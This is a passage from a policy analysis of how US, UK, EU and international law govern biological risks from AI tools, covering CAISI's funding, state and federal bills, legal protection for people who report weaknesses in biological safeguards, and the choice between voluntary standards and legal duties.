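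CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI employs some of the government's best technical staff, so it mainly lacks independence and authority. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI also test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones. This additional testing would require more money.

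An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary here too, and the review covers only cybersecurity.

State laws impose the binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a university's genome model falls far outside it. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

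In September 2026 California's governor signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. He did not sign AB 1864, a bill on biological threats, that day, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that AB 1864 would require AI models to follow federal screening standards.

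Several federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more authority.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would make large developers publish risk reports and hire a licensed auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports.
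- S. 3952 would have CAISI develop voluntary standards and tests, and includes measures against the use of AI to develop biological threats.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026).

None of these appears to require managed access to biological AI tools or create a place to report weaknesses in biological safeguards. The proposed Pathogen Data Board, which isn't law either, would govern data. SecureBio wants a national standard for access, so that unverified users don't get advanced biological capabilities by default.

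### Britain's testing institute

The UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but it has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer reports that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that weren't published. AISI also has close links to people who can act on its findings. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

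In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that a government department regularly assess the risks of biological tools, and that AISI and the national research funder support work on safeguards. AISI has since done some of that research, including its study of data exclusion. But Britain's Parliament doesn't appear to be considering a bill that would turn such findings into legal duties for developers.

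### Protection for people who report weaknesses

People who test biological safeguards have legal worries that software testers don't. In the US, developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a crime punishable by up to life in prison. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who possess dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they planned to build a weapon (Fortune, 2026). The offence Congress added then has an exception for genuine research and other peaceful purposes. That exception should protect an honest tester, but a prosecutor or jury would decide whether it applied, and only after the testing was done.

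Testing only on a computer avoids this problem but leaves others. A company might still sue over its terms of service. Carter and Butchello note that export controls can also apply to databases shared internationally but not made public. Published information is often exempt, but a tester who privately sends details of a screening failure to a foreign toolmaker might need legal advice first. A restricted vulnerability database with members in several countries would raise the same question.

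Recent proposals for legal protection mostly cover companies. SecureBio proposes limiting the liability of developers that submit their models to independent tests and deal with the risks found. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend legal protection for organisations that test and audit properly. Neither proposal would clearly help an outsider who finds a weakness in someone else's system.

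Legal protection for outside testers could cover people who test with permission or on their own copy of a tool, use only harmless sequences, and report privately to a named body. Companies could promise not to sue, and prosecutors could announce a policy like the one for software testers. A full exemption from criminal law would need legislation.

Toolmakers also have a legal reason to dislike reports. A report proves that the company knew about a weakness, which could count against it in court if someone later exploited it. US politicians disagree about how liable developers should be. A draft bill from a House Democrat would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Complete immunity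 would give companies less reason to fix weaknesses. Protection that lasts only while a company is making a prompt repair would be better, because it rewards the company for acting on reports.

### Developers in other countries

A US law can't force a developer in China to test a model or check its users. If American rules are strict, users could also switch to free, capable open-weight models from China.

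The EU has more reach, because foreign companies must obey the AI Act to offer their models there, and some will then apply the same practices everywhere. This gives the EU influence over companies with European customers, but little over a group that posts a model's weights online and has no business in Europe.

International agreements don't yet provide enforceable rules for biological AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or means of enforcement, and the AI principles of the OECD and G7 are voluntary. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend talks between the United States and China on AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to earlier talks on nuclear terrorism. Both governments have reason to fear a pandemic, which makes a narrow agreement plausible, but neither could easily verify what the other's laboratories were doing.

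### Voluntary standards or legal duties

Supporters of voluntary standards can point to how quickly people have acted without a law. Toolmakers had a first fix for the weakness the Paraphrase Project found within two weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic limited biology on their public models though no federal law required it. Legislation is slower. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but its technical standards for high-risk systems won't be ready until at least late 2026 or early 2027. A badly written law could also slow medical research for years before anyone amended it.

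The best evidence that legal duties are needed is that, without them, only about 3% of biological AI tools have any safeguards. Large companies have also weakened their practices. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report, and in early 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause development in some circumstances with reporting and plans for reducing risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give an economic explanation. A company that suffers a cyberattack bears part of the cost, so it has a reason to pay for security, but the harm from a biological attack would fall almost entirely on the public.

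Leading AI companies are now asking for rules. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements. These would include common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In June, Anthropic had proposed that developers answer to a government agency. These requests are weak evidence that the rules would work. Big companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor, which is why Vice President JD Vance and others are suspicious when they ask for regulation.

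The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a compromise in which the government sets the goals and licenses private auditors to check whether companies meet them. Auditors can update their tests faster than a legislature can update a law. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose customers. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors and repeating some of their tests.

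Legal duties make most sense for the few companies with the strongest general-purpose models, because these companies can afford audits and their mistakes could affect everyone. Such duties would work less well for the developers of hundreds of university tools. Most of these developers lack safeguards because they have no money or guidance for them, and fines would not provide either. Funders could require managed access for the riskiest tools and pay for the access platform in the same grant.
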